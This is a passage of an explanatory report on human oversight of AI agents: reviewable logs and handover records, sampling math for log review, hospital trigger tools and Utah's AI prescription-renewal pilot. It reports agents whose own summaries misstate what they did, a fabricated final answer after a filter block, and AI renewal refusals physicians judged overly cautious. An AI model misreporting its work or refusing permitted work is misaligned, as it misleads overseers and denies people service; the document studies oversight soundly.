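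Radiology has faced this shortage for years. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways to use AI when radiologists are scarce. It can replace one of the two radiologists who would normally read each mammogram, sort the mammograms by how likely they are to show cancer, or advise the radiologist during the reading. Each has a drawback. Sorting, for example, gives radiologists a pile with far more cancers than usual, and they may become more or less ready to call something suspicious without noticing the change. AI can also help a non-expert reviewer, but a wrong suggestion could mislead that person as it misled the inexperienced radiologists. Moving the only specialist into full-time review is also unwise, since people who stop doing a job may gradually lose the skill to judge it.

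If none of this is enough and nobody can recognise an error on the list that could seriously hurt someone, the deployer should take that part of the work away from the agent. The clinics could have the agent set aside every renewal of a kidney-dependent drug until a pharmacist is available, and keep handling the prescriptions their own staff can check.

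## Writing logs and handover records that another person can act on

A deployer that has found the right reviewer still has to decide what that reviewer will read. A pharmacist who knows which drugs depend on kidney function can miss a wrong dose if the dose is on line 12 of a log and the blood test is on line 140. Most agents produce a log automatically, and it may well contain everything that happened. But in the studies so far, people reading complete logs missed a lot, and a better layout saved them some time without clearly helping them catch more errors. Hospitals and refineries have dealt for much longer with the related problem of how one person tells the next what state the work is in.

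### Why a complete log can be unreadable

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same five agents handled two questions. A question about presidents' birthplaces produced a log of 90 messages and 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read at an ordinary speed. A question about how often a certain baseball player batted in 1977 produced 71 messages and 6,368 words. The agents consistently got both questions wrong, so someone would have had good reason to read the logs. The right answer to the first question was Braintree and Honolulu, but a reviewer can't tell from a wrong pair of cities which of the 90 messages contains the mistake.

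Epperson and colleagues also interviewed five Microsoft developers who build such systems. The developers save all the messages to a single text file and read through it afterwards. One task can easily produce 50 to 100 messages, and some are hard to interpret even on their own, such as the output of a script that an agent wrote. The developers found this work cumbersome despite their expertise with these systems.

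Logs can be hard to review because of their order as well as their length. A log lists events as they happened, but answering a reviewer's question usually requires connecting events from different parts of the run. *Atlas* (2026), a study of how researchers make sense of long agent runs, gives several examples. A reader may have to move between distant entries and remember the details of both to compare two findings, or return to the first instructions and trace everything that followed to connect a result to the original goal. Approaches that the agent tried and dropped are especially hard to recover because the final output omits them. Participants in the study drew their own tables and graphs for questions they could not easily answer from the log.

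Some questions have no clear answer in the log. Passi and Singh note that users often can't tell why an agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed strategy halfway. Builders tend to display whatever the system can easily produce, such as a scrolling list of tool calls, but this does little to help a user notice that the agent has kept false information. Passi and Singh want transparency to be "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning that builders show the few cues that let a person recognise a failure in time to act.

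### What people missed in a standard log

Researchers at Microsoft tested some of these ideas in three studies, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Its log contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

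In the first study, participants gave the agent three everyday tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that ran to the end, 16 produced a wrong result. Ordering a pizza failed in one of nine attempts. In that case, the log listed three items as added to the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Collecting all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site failed in five of ten attempts, mostly because the agent had not scrolled down to the relevant examples.

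The third task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts failed. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residency affects the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching then.

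Nobody needed special training to understand these errors. The participants probably missed them because an estimated price is one line in a long, repetitive text and looks much like a price the agent had found. A reviewer who knows enough about the subject can therefore still miss errors in a bad log. Some participants also saw a problem and accepted it. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this rather defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

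### Three other ways to show the same run

For the second study, the researchers built three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display gave a written justification of the answer, with links to the screenshots behind it. The specification display was organized by requirement rather than by the order of events. It listed each requirement for a correct answer, ticked or not, followed by the agent's assumptions. For a Friday train ticket, for example, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for Friday trains.

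Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one, and the full log was always available.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

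People did worst with the flowchart and best with the specification, but the evidence for this ranking is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 good judgements out of 23. Each display also had its own questions, so the specification may have had easier ones. People also spent longer with the specification, which could explain some of the gain.

The participants' explanations are more informative than the scores. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one added that they might have done it much the same way. But an agent can have a sensible plan and carry it out badly. Similarly, some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed read an agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Unlike a flowchart, which draws attention to the plan, a list of requirements makes the reader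 compare the result with the request.

Some participants felt lost because the specification left out the order of events. They went back to the full log eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. One participant still preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. With the other displays, this participant had seen "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

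### Faster, but more confident when wrong

The third study tested a new display that kept the full log and added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the passages and screenshots that supported it. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unknown whether the agent had met it, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log, and half the answers in each set were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could look things up in a browser.

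Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

When participants correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary log. This 41-second saving, with a typical spread of about 62 seconds, gives an effect size of −0.65 after a correction for small samples (negative values mean less time). Across all answers, not just the errors people found, the saving was about 12 seconds, an effect size of −0.29.

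Accuracy hardly changed. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display (37 of 48) and 73% with the ordinary log (35 of 48), an effect size of 0.18. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either format, so the detection rate didn't improve in this small sample. The two extra correct judgements came from participants wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers with the new display.

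Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary log. The difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who missed an error with the new display was more confident than about 80% of those who missed one with the ordinary log.

All of these estimates are uncertain because the sample was so small. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on errors found runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may be no saving. The interval for accuracy, −0.52 to 0.94, is consistent with a real improvement or with some harm. The interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. Everyone in the sample worked in technology, and the questions needed no professional knowledge, so the study doesn't show whether a pharmacist would benefit more than a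 clerk.

The rise in confidence is still a warning for anyone who designs a record. The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to it. They had prepared the display by hand but followed the agent's log even where it was wrong, so participants saw a tick wherever the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Participants also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One said they could verify single facts but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have.

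### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) notes that many agents comment on their steps as they work and add a summary at the end. The software around the model records the tool calls and results as they happen, but the model writes the commentary and summary as it writes any other text. They can therefore be fluent and plausible without matching what the agent did or why. Passi and Singh consider such explanations a poor and possibly harmful substitute for a reliable record, partly because their faults are hard to detect.

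A summary also tends to repeat the agent's mistakes. If an agent wrongly concludes that the cart has three items, its report will probably list three items. Asking the agent to explain again may not help, since the second explanation may rest on the same error.

The agent's commentary can still point a reviewer to an important decision, and the reviewer can compare the commentary with the recorded calls. If the prescription agent reports that it looked at the latest blood tests, a clerk who has learned to read the log can search for the call that retrieved them. Finding the call shows only that the agent had the results, not that they affected its decision. A good record therefore uses the recorded calls and the organisation's own systems as much as possible, and labels anything else as the agent's statement.

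### What a reviewable record needs

No study has tested a complete format for such a record. The list below draws on the errors people missed and the information they asked for.

- Task as understood: the user's request in the original words, next to the agent's interpretation and the requirements that the result has to meet.
- Assumptions: whatever the agent filled in because nobody had specified it or because it couldn't find the information. An estimated price should carry the label "estimate" wherever it appears.
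- Sources: the documents, databases and web pages that the agent opened, with their dates, and anything that it looked for without success.
- Rejected options: approaches that the agent tried and dropped, and alternatives that could have changed the result.
- Irreversible actions: every change the agent made outside its own workspace that nobody can fully undo. Reversible changes belong here too, with a note on how to undo them and until when.
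- First checks: the few values that a specialist would look at first, placed side by side.

Software can easily produce some of these items. The log for the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" had 201 events, but a list of outside changes would have had two lines. To produce such a list, the builder only needs to mark in advance which tools can change something. Assumptions are harder to collect because an agent may not detect that it has made one. A second AI system could look for them, but it will also miss some.

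An expert needs to be involved in the first checks at least once. Ryo, the biologist who plotted the positions of a fly's front legs, also plotted the speed of a leg, with a line at the threshold between labeling it as on the ground and labeling it as swinging through the air. He shaded the periods when the fly was walking, because a fly also moves its legs when it stands still and grooms itself, and the two labels are meaningless then. A programmer who designed this display alone might well have left out the shading.

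The short record should link to the full log, not replace it. Participants in the second Microsoft study liked the full log least of the four displays, but those asked which display best helped them check an answer ranked it first. The law may also require the deployer to keep the full log. Passi and Singh add that readers need different amounts of detail. An expert on a high-stakes task probably needs the individual actions and tool calls, while a novice may need alerts and a simpler summary.

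### One renewal, recorded twice

Take the clinics' renewal at last year's dose for the patient whose kidney function has fallen. A poor record of this run might read:

> Renewal 4417 complete. Patient identity verified. Dose consistent with record. Recent laboratory results reviewed. No interactions found. Renewed for six months.

All of this could be true, and a clerk would have no reason to object to it. But a pharmacist would have to open the log to find out which results the agent looked at and what they were.

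Here is a better record of the same run. The drug and all the values are invented. The kidney figure is an estimate from a blood test, and a lower number means the kidneys filter less.

| Item | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First checks | Kidney function: 38 on February 12, down from 71 a year earlier. Dose: 500 mg twice a day, unchanged | Laboratory system and prescription record |
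| Task as understood | The patient asked for "the usual tablets" and mentioned feeling tired. The agent treated this as a routine renewal | Patient's message and agent's statement |
| Assumption | Last year's dose is still right. No clinician has confirmed it since March of last year | Agent's statement and prescription record |
| Sources | Opened: prescription, blood tests, other medicines. Not opened: notes of the last visit | Tool calls |
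| Rejected option | Setting the request aside for a pharmacist. Reason given: the dose matched the record | Agent's statement, unconfirmed |
| Irreversible action | Prescription sent to the pharmacy at 10:42. The clinic can cancel it until the patient collects the drug | Tool calls and clinic rules |

A pharmacist can see the likely problem in the first row within seconds. A clerk can too, if the pharmacist has set a value below which a renewal must go on hold. A rule that simple should run automatically before the prescription goes out, so the record will matter most in cases that no rule covers, such as the patient's tiredness. The tiredness may mean nothing, but a physician might want to know about it, and the first record left it out.

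The last column shows how far to trust each entry. The laboratory result comes straight from the laboratory's system, while the reason for not involving a pharmacist is only what the agent wrote. The table has no ticks because a tick beside "laboratory results reviewed" would have given the reader very little information.

### What hospitals learned about handovers

A handover record is written so that the next person or agent can continue unfinished work, rather than judge finished work as a reviewer does. The best evidence that a fixed structure helps comes from a large trial in hospitals, which hand over patients at every change of shift.

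Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied residents, who are physicians in training, on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The residents learned to hand over each patient in five steps, with the initials I-PASS:

- Illness severity: how sick the patient is.
- Patient summary: what has happened and what the current plan is.
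- Action list: what the next physician has to do.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong, and what to do then.
- Synthesis by receiver: the physician taking over repeats the main points back.

The hospitals expected a written and an oral handover for every patient. They gave the residents a two-hour workshop and practice sessions, and senior physicians observed handovers and gave feedback.

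The researchers measured errors across 10,740 admissions, for six months before the change and for six months at the same time of year after it. Nurses searched the patients' records for possible errors. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and injuries caused by such errors fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The oral handover took 2.5 minutes per patient, about the same as before.

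The trial had no comparison group that kept the old method, so something else could have improved care over the same period. But the hospitals started at different times, and unpreventable injuries stayed about the same, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. Starmer and colleagues tested the form together with training and feedback, so its separate effect is unknown, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy it. Three of the nine hospitals saw no significant fall in errors, even though their handovers improved.

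The clinics in the example should also look at the types of error. Diagnostic errors fell by about a third, but medication errors fell only from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions, which could be chance. A clear handover helps the next physician know what to watch for, but it may do little about a wrong dose already in the prescription record.

Later work suggests that handover records are easier to improve than patient outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 handovers and found improvements in eight of nine elements after 18 months, but no significant change in hospital readmissions. Staff also have to keep using the form. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73%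 to 96% and halved communication errors. A deployer can build the template into the software that staff already use, and for an agent's work that software can fill in much of it automatically. The main trial involved only trainees, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* treats long-term use of I-PASS by experienced physicians as an open question.

### The logbook at Texas City

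On March 23, 2005, explosions at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025). The board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes a handover that left out almost everything the next shift needed.

During the night, operators had begun restarting a unit after maintenance. They filled the bottom of a 170-foot tower and the equipment around it with a flammable liquid called raffinate, then stopped and left the rest to the day shift. The written procedure covered only an uninterrupted startup. The lead operator who did the filling worked from a small control room near the tower and did not record which steps were complete. The operator left about an hour early, after briefly describing the work to a supervisor and to the night operator in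 the central control room. The logbook there had one line about the work: "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with" ("pack" is refinery jargon for "fill"). Elsewhere, the CSB report quotes the entry in different, shorter words.

The day operator took the line to mean that only the tower contained liquid, but the heat exchangers and pipes were full too. This mattered because operators usually began a startup with a high level in the tower, expecting it to drop as liquid moved into the other equipment. The day operator spoke to the night operator, who had not filled the tower and could add little. The experienced day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift.

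The day operator also misunderstood an instruction about which of two products could not go to storage. A lead operator had passed it on by phone and radio, and nobody wrote it down. The lead operator meant the light product, but the day operator thought it was the heavy one, the liquid at the bottom of the tower, and closed the valve that let it out. About 16 minutes before the explosions, the instrument showed a level of about 8 feet and falling, when the real level was 158 feet.

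The procedure did have spaces for initials, but some of the initials were worse than blanks. A supervisor initialed the check of alarms and instruments although most of the alarms had not been tested. A trainee, on a supervisor's orders, initialed steps that required adequate staffing and the correction of unsafe conditions. Anyone relying on the form would have believed this work had been done. The green ticks in the Microsoft study had the same weakness.

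The CSB treated the poor communication as a cause of the disaster and blamed management for it. BP had no policy for communication between shifts at Texas City, although its Grangemouth refinery in the United Kingdom had studied the problem and adopted one. A better logbook entry still might not have prevented the disaster, because the CSB also found faulty instruments, too few staff and poor supervision, and the false level reading would have misled even a well-informed operator.

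The control screens had a related fault. They showed how much liquid was entering the unit on one page and how much was leaving on another, so the imbalance was easy to overlook. The first row of the better prescription record avoids this by putting the kidney result beside the dose.

### A handover template

The proposed template below combines the I-PASS steps with the information that was missing at Texas City. The deployer would have to adapt it to the work.

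| Item | What to write | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| State of the work | Which steps are finished, half finished or not started, and what is still running | Software, or anyone who can read the log |
| Outside changes | What the agent or a person has changed, when, and how to undo it | Software, or anyone who can read the log |
| Faults | Tools that failed, missing data, alarms that did not go off | Anyone for visible faults; an expert for faults that show only in the results |
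| Departures from procedure | Steps that someone skipped or did differently | Anyone, if there is a written procedure; an expert decides whether it matters |
| Unconfirmed assumptions | What the work relies on that nobody has checked | Anyone can copy the known ones; an expert looks for others |
| Seriousness | What could happen if nobody acts, and how soon | Expert, though anyone can copy a deadline |
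| Next actions | What to do, who will do it and by when | Anyone for routine steps; an expert for decisions about the substance |
| If things go wrong | Which signs to watch for and how to respond | Expert |
| Receiver's summary | The situation and the next step, in the receiver's own words | The person taking over |

A non-expert who doesn't know an answer should write "unknown" and leave the item open. This is hard because a form with gaps looks like bad work, and people may feel pressure to complete it. Managers have to accept open items and make sure an expert sees them. The template should also record who made each entry, so the next person can tell a pharmacist's judgement from a clerk's guess.

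When an agent hands work to a person, that person needs to know why the agent stopped, what decision it needs, and what it has already done, so a record marked only "needs review" is not enough. The most dangerous thing to leave out is a half-finished change. For example, if the agent has cancelled a patient's old prescription but not issued the new one, the patient may run out of the drug while the request waits. The record should also include the name of the person the agent should contact.

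The person may also want to correct one step and let the agent continue. Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger, which saves the agents' state before every message so that a developer can go back to an earlier point, edit a message, and run the work again from there. The 14 people who tried it mostly edited messages to give more detailed instructions, simplify a task or change the plan. In a real deployment, the handover would also have to list what such a reset can't reverse, such as a prescription the agent has already sent.

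When a person hands work to an agent, the check is slightly different, because an agent can repeat its instructions fluently and still act on a misreading of them. The person should look at the agent's plan and first few actions instead of relying on its summary.

The CSB notes that communication between shifts works best when it is both spoken and written and the receiver can respond. Ideally the person who did the work leads the conversation, which didn't happen at Texas City. With an agent, nobody on the outgoing shift has done the work, so a reviewer who has skimmed a few logs is in much the same position as the night operator there. That reviewer should state which runs they read, which they skimmed and which they never opened.

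A long task can also pass from one agent run to the next, and the new run may start with only the files and notes that the last one left. As notes are copied between runs, a guess can end up recorded as a fact. For example, the first run notes "no recent kidney test found, assumed normal", the second copies "kidney function normal", and by the third nobody can tell from the notes that no recent test was found. Each assumption should therefore keep its label and source until someone confirms it. The notes should also list abandoned approaches and why the agent dropped them, or the next run may repeat them. None of the studies above tested handovers between runs, but these notes are a sensible place for a person to check the work because they are much shorter than the log and an error in them can affect all later work.

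For the prescription in the example, a handover from a clerk to the evening pharmacist might look like this:

> I cancelled the prescription for renewal 4417 at 11:05, before the patient collected it. The patient's kidney function is 38, down from 71 last year, and the dose is unchanged. The patient has tablets until Thursday and mentioned feeling tired. Nobody has told the patient about the delay. I don't know whether the dose is safe or whether the patient should keep taking the tablets until Thursday. Please decide tonight whether a physician needs to call.

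The clerk didn't need to know pharmacology to write this, and the pharmacist can act on it without opening the log. The most urgent question on the page, which the clerk couldn't answer, is about the remaining tablets.

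## Deciding which logs are read, and by whom

A better record makes each log quicker to judge, but reading all 10,000 of the clinics' monthly logs would still take about 333 hours. Most deployers will read only some of their logs. They can draw logs at random, choose those where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm, or have generalists read everything and pass doubtful cases to an expert. Random sampling is a decent way to find out that an agent makes mistakes but a poor way to stop them. If generalists read first, the review can catch only the errors they flag.

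### How many logs a random sample needs

Suppose a share *p* of logs contains an error, and a reviewer who reads a faulty log notices the error with probability *s*, the detection rate. Reading one random log then leads to a catch with probability *p* × *s*. If each log is an independent draw, the chance of catching nothing in *n* logs is (1 − *p* × *s*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one error, that figure has to fall to 5%, which gives

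*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p* × *s*)

When errors are rare, this is very close to 3 / (*p* × *s*). If one renewal in 200 is wrong, *p* is 0.5% and the clinics have 50 errors a month.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | Logs needed | Hours at two minutes per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 598 | 20 |
| Expert | 57.1% | 1,048 | 35 |
| Non-expert | 16.7% | 3,587 | 120 |

The two lower detection rates are those of the advanced programmers and beginners in the small study by Dissanayake and colleagues. They are only an illustration, and pharmacists and clerks would have different rates.

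Catching at least one error is a modest goal. Each of the three samples in the table will catch about three of the month's 50 errors on average, and the other 47 will go undetected. The sample is still useful if the clinics learn from the three errors and fix the cause.

A sample in which the reviewer finds no errors is harder to interpret. If the expert reads 1,048 logs and finds none, the clinics can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.5% of renewals are wrong. If the non-expert gets the same result, the error rate could still be as high as 1.7%, or about 170 wrong renewals a month. A manager who reads "1,048 logs checked, no errors found" can't tell which case applies without knowing who checked them and what share of errors that person tends to miss.

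### What an expert may cost

The non-expert has to read 3,587 logs to do what the expert does with 1,048, so the expert can cost up to 3.4 times as much per log before the non-expert is cheaper. The error rate hardly affects this limit, because *n* is roughly 3 / (*p* × *s*) and *p* cancels out, leaving the ratio of the two detection rates, 57.1 / 16.7. If a clerk costs $25 an hour and both people take two minutes per log, a pharmacist costs less overall at up to about $85 an hour. If the pharmacist takes twice as long per log, the limit drops to about $43.

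This calculation overstates the non-expert's value because it assumes that they have some chance of noticing every error. A detection rate of 16.7% could mean that the person always recognises one kind of error in six and never recognises the other five. If the agent keeps making one of those five, the clerk can read all 10,000 logs and find nothing, which isn't worthwhile at any wage. A clerk without a checklist would probably never notice a dose that is outdated because the patient's kidney function has fallen. Most reviewers will be somewhere between these two cases, so a deployer should do the calculation separately for each serious kind of error on its list.

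### Two stages, a random tenth or the riskiest tenth

Two-stage review sends experts only the doubtful cases, but it catches an error only if a generalist flags it and an expert confirms it. If generalists flag 30% of the real errors and experts confirm 90% of those, the review catches 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. Perfect experts would raise this only to 30%, while training the generalists to flag 40% would raise it to 36%, so the money is better spent on the generalists than on better experts.

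The hours depend on how many correct renewals the generalists also flag. If they flag 5%, the experts receive about 512 cases a month, 15 of which contain an error. The table below compares this with experts reading all the logs, a random tenth, or the tenth that involves drugs whose dosing depends on kidney function. It assumes that this last tenth contains 60% of all errors, that experts catch 90% of the errors in the logs they read, and that a generalist costs $25 an hour and an expert $60.

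| Plan | Generalist hours | Expert hours | Errors caught, out of 50 | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts read everything | 0 | 333 | 45 | $444 |
| Experts read a random tenth | 0 | 33 | 4.5 | $444 |
| Generalists read everything, experts read what they flag | 333 | 17 | 13.5 | $693 |
| Experts read the riskiest tenth | 0 | 33 | 27 | $74 |

Two-stage review catches 27% of errors, compared with 9% for the random tenth, and needs half the expert hours. But it takes ten times as many hours in total and has the highest cost per error. It makes sense mainly where no more expert time can be bought, or where generalists have to read the logs anyway. The saving in expert time also depends on experts reviewing flagged cases quickly. If they spend ten minutes on each, which seems likely for cases that somebody has already found doubtful, they need 85 hours.

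The 90% detection rate is also too high for the plans where experts read logs without being pointed to an error, because finding an error is harder than confirming one that somebody has flagged. At a detection rate of 57.1%, experts would find about three errors a month in the random tenth and about 17 in the risky tenth.

Reviewing the risky tenth does so well because we assume it contains 60% of the errors. If errors were spread evenly, it would do no better than reviewing a random tenth. It matches the two-stage plan if the risky tenth contains 30% of the errors, which is not hard to achieve when a pharmacist chooses the category. But the pharmacist chose it based on known errors, so other kinds of errors could go unnoticed in the 9,000 renewals that nobody reads.

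Reading a small random sample of the rest guards against this, but slowly. Under the same assumptions, the other 9,000 renewals contain 20 errors, a rate of 0.22%. A pharmacist who catches 90% of errors and reads 200 of these logs a month would need about seven and a half months to have a 95% chance of finding one error. That is a long time for a serious error, so the clinics would also want other warnings, such as complaints and calls from pharmacists who dispense the drugs.

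### Clues that point to the right logs

Hospitals have a well-developed method of reading a few records closely. *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009) sets out the method's rules, written for the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US nonprofit. Hospitals use the tool to count injuries to patients that medical care caused or contributed to. They need it because staff report only 10% to 20% of errors, and 90% to 95% of those reported did no harm.

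Every two weeks, the hospital draws ten random records of discharged adults. Two people with clinical backgrounds, such as nurses, pharmacists or respiratory therapists, review all ten independently. Experienced nurses have done best. The reviewers look through the most useful parts of each record in a set order, starting with the discharge codes and the discharge summary, instead of reading it from front to back. They search for triggers, which are clues that something may have gone wrong.

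One trigger is a doubling of creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail. A reviewer who finds it checks whether the patient was taking a drug that can damage the kidneys, and whether an existing illness explains the rise instead. Most triggers do not involve an injury. The two reviewers then compare notes and agree on a summary. A physician reviews the summary with them, without reading the records, and makes the final decision on which injuries count and how severe they were.

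Reviewers get 20 minutes per record, however long it is. In early tests, they tended to pick thin, easy records, which made the sample unrepresentative. With the limit, they will miss some injuries in thick records, but Griffin and Resar accept this because the aim is to track the rate of harm over time, not to find every case. The two reviewers together spend about 13 hours a month reading.

This is two-stage review, but the first readers have domain expertise. The physician can't find an injury that both first readers missed, so the method depends on their knowing what care normally looks like. The older design from the Harvard Medical Practice Study also has a health professional, usually a nurse, do the first reading. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, lists that design among the main ways to measure harm.

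Having two independent first readers also helps. If each of the clinics' generalists flags 30% of errors, independently of the other, together they flag 1 − 0.7² = 51%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because two clerks who don't know pharmacology will tend to miss the same errors.

A deployer can copy this method but would need a larger sample. *The Global Trigger Tool*, a review of the evidence, reports that trigger tools find harm in about 29% of admissions. At that rate, a sample of nine records has a 95% chance of including at least one injury. But at the clinics' error rate of 0.5%, a monthly sample of 20 logs would contain an error only about one month in ten. According to the same review, nobody can reliably establish how accurate trigger tools are, because there is no perfect count of injuries to compare them with.

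Triggers are probably the more useful part to copy, since software can search every log for them. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they ran a plain text search, with no human reading, over 184 failed agent runs. In 26 of the 58 runs by Magentic-One, a content filter had stopped the agent that directed the others, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. A person reading only the answers could easily have missed this.

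The clinics could search the logs for renewals of drugs that depend on kidney function where no tool call retrieved a recent blood test. A missing step is one of the easier things to search for in an agent's logs. Hospitals' triggers would not help much with this error, because the Global Trigger Tool deliberately leaves out harm from omitted care.

A reviewer with limited time also needs to know where in the log to start. In the runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible much later. A reviewer who reads only the last page will often see the failure but not its cause.

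Airlines review their flight recordings in a similar way. In flight data monitoring, software scans the data from routine flights for values outside set limits, such as an unusually steep descent close to the ground. People with flying experience then interpret the events it flags, because a steep descent can be a careless approach or a sensible response to a late instruction from air traffic control, and the data alone may not show which.

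### Utah's prescription pilot

The closest real case to the invented clinics is in Utah. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew existing prescriptions through an AI system from a company called Doctronic. The system verifies the patient's identity, compares the prescription with a pharmacy database and asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides have signed despite its title, reduces human review in three phases:

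- For the first 250 patients, licensed physicians review every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and the company analyses the escalated cases every quarter.

Press accounts of the rule differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would be much stricter than reviewing 250 patients in total. The programme covers 191 drugs, so 250 patients with one prescription each would average little more than one patient per drug, and physicians could finish the first phase without seeing any renewals of some drugs. The list includes metformin, a common diabetes drug that can be dangerous when the kidneys work poorly.

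The first phase is also too short to rule out a low rate of dangerous renewals. If physicians found none among 250 patients and never missed one, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they caught only 57.1% of dangerous renewals, it could be as high as 2.1%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 31% of the system's decisions not to renew overly cautious, which is about 9% of all requests.

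The 97% figure can hide unsafe renewals because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it. If the first physician correctly spots a problem and the second misses it, the renewal still counts as appropriate. Suppose each physician would object to an unsafe renewal 57.1% of the time, independently of the other. Both would object in only 33% of unsafe cases, while at least one would object in 82%. To measure safety, the clinics should count a renewal as doubtful if either physician objects, and then find out who was right.

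The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged the renewals on information the AI system gathered. They could ask for more, and did so in 9% of the recommended renewals, but a reviewer who doesn't think to ask about a blood test will agree with a system that didn't ask either. Physicians also disagree among themselves, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. It also reports that the state had started an independent evaluation. An early update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page described the reported disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most and noted no serious safety incidents, but Doctronic supplied the risk ratings.

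The medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision. That is a fair answer for the first phase, but not for later phases with less review. The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after launch. Physicians read the cases, but the five-member board overseeing the programme consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report from July. Its members would need help to judge whether a disagreement over a blood pressure drug is trivial.

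Utah's later pilots have stricter rules. In one of them, an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that prescriptions for the first 100 patients are reviewed before they go out. Those for the next 400 are reviewed weekly, after they go out, followed by a monthly check of at least 10%. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews.

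Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists two conditions the company must meet to move on, besides reaching a number of patients. The app must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases, and it must not miss any "hard stop", a case where the patient should not get the drug at all. Doctronic's system would fail the first condition at 91% and pass it at 97%, so how agreement is counted matters as much as the threshold.

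The hard-stop condition is a good idea because it separates dangerous errors from ordinary differences of opinion. But it is weak evidence when few patients have a reason for refusal. If ten of the first 100 patients do, and the app stops all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of such cases in general.

### How much review an agent needs

Agreement rates alone aren't enough to determine how much review an agent needs, because a harmless disagreement counts as much as a dangerous one. A deployer needs to estimate how often the agent is wrong and how serious a missed error would be.

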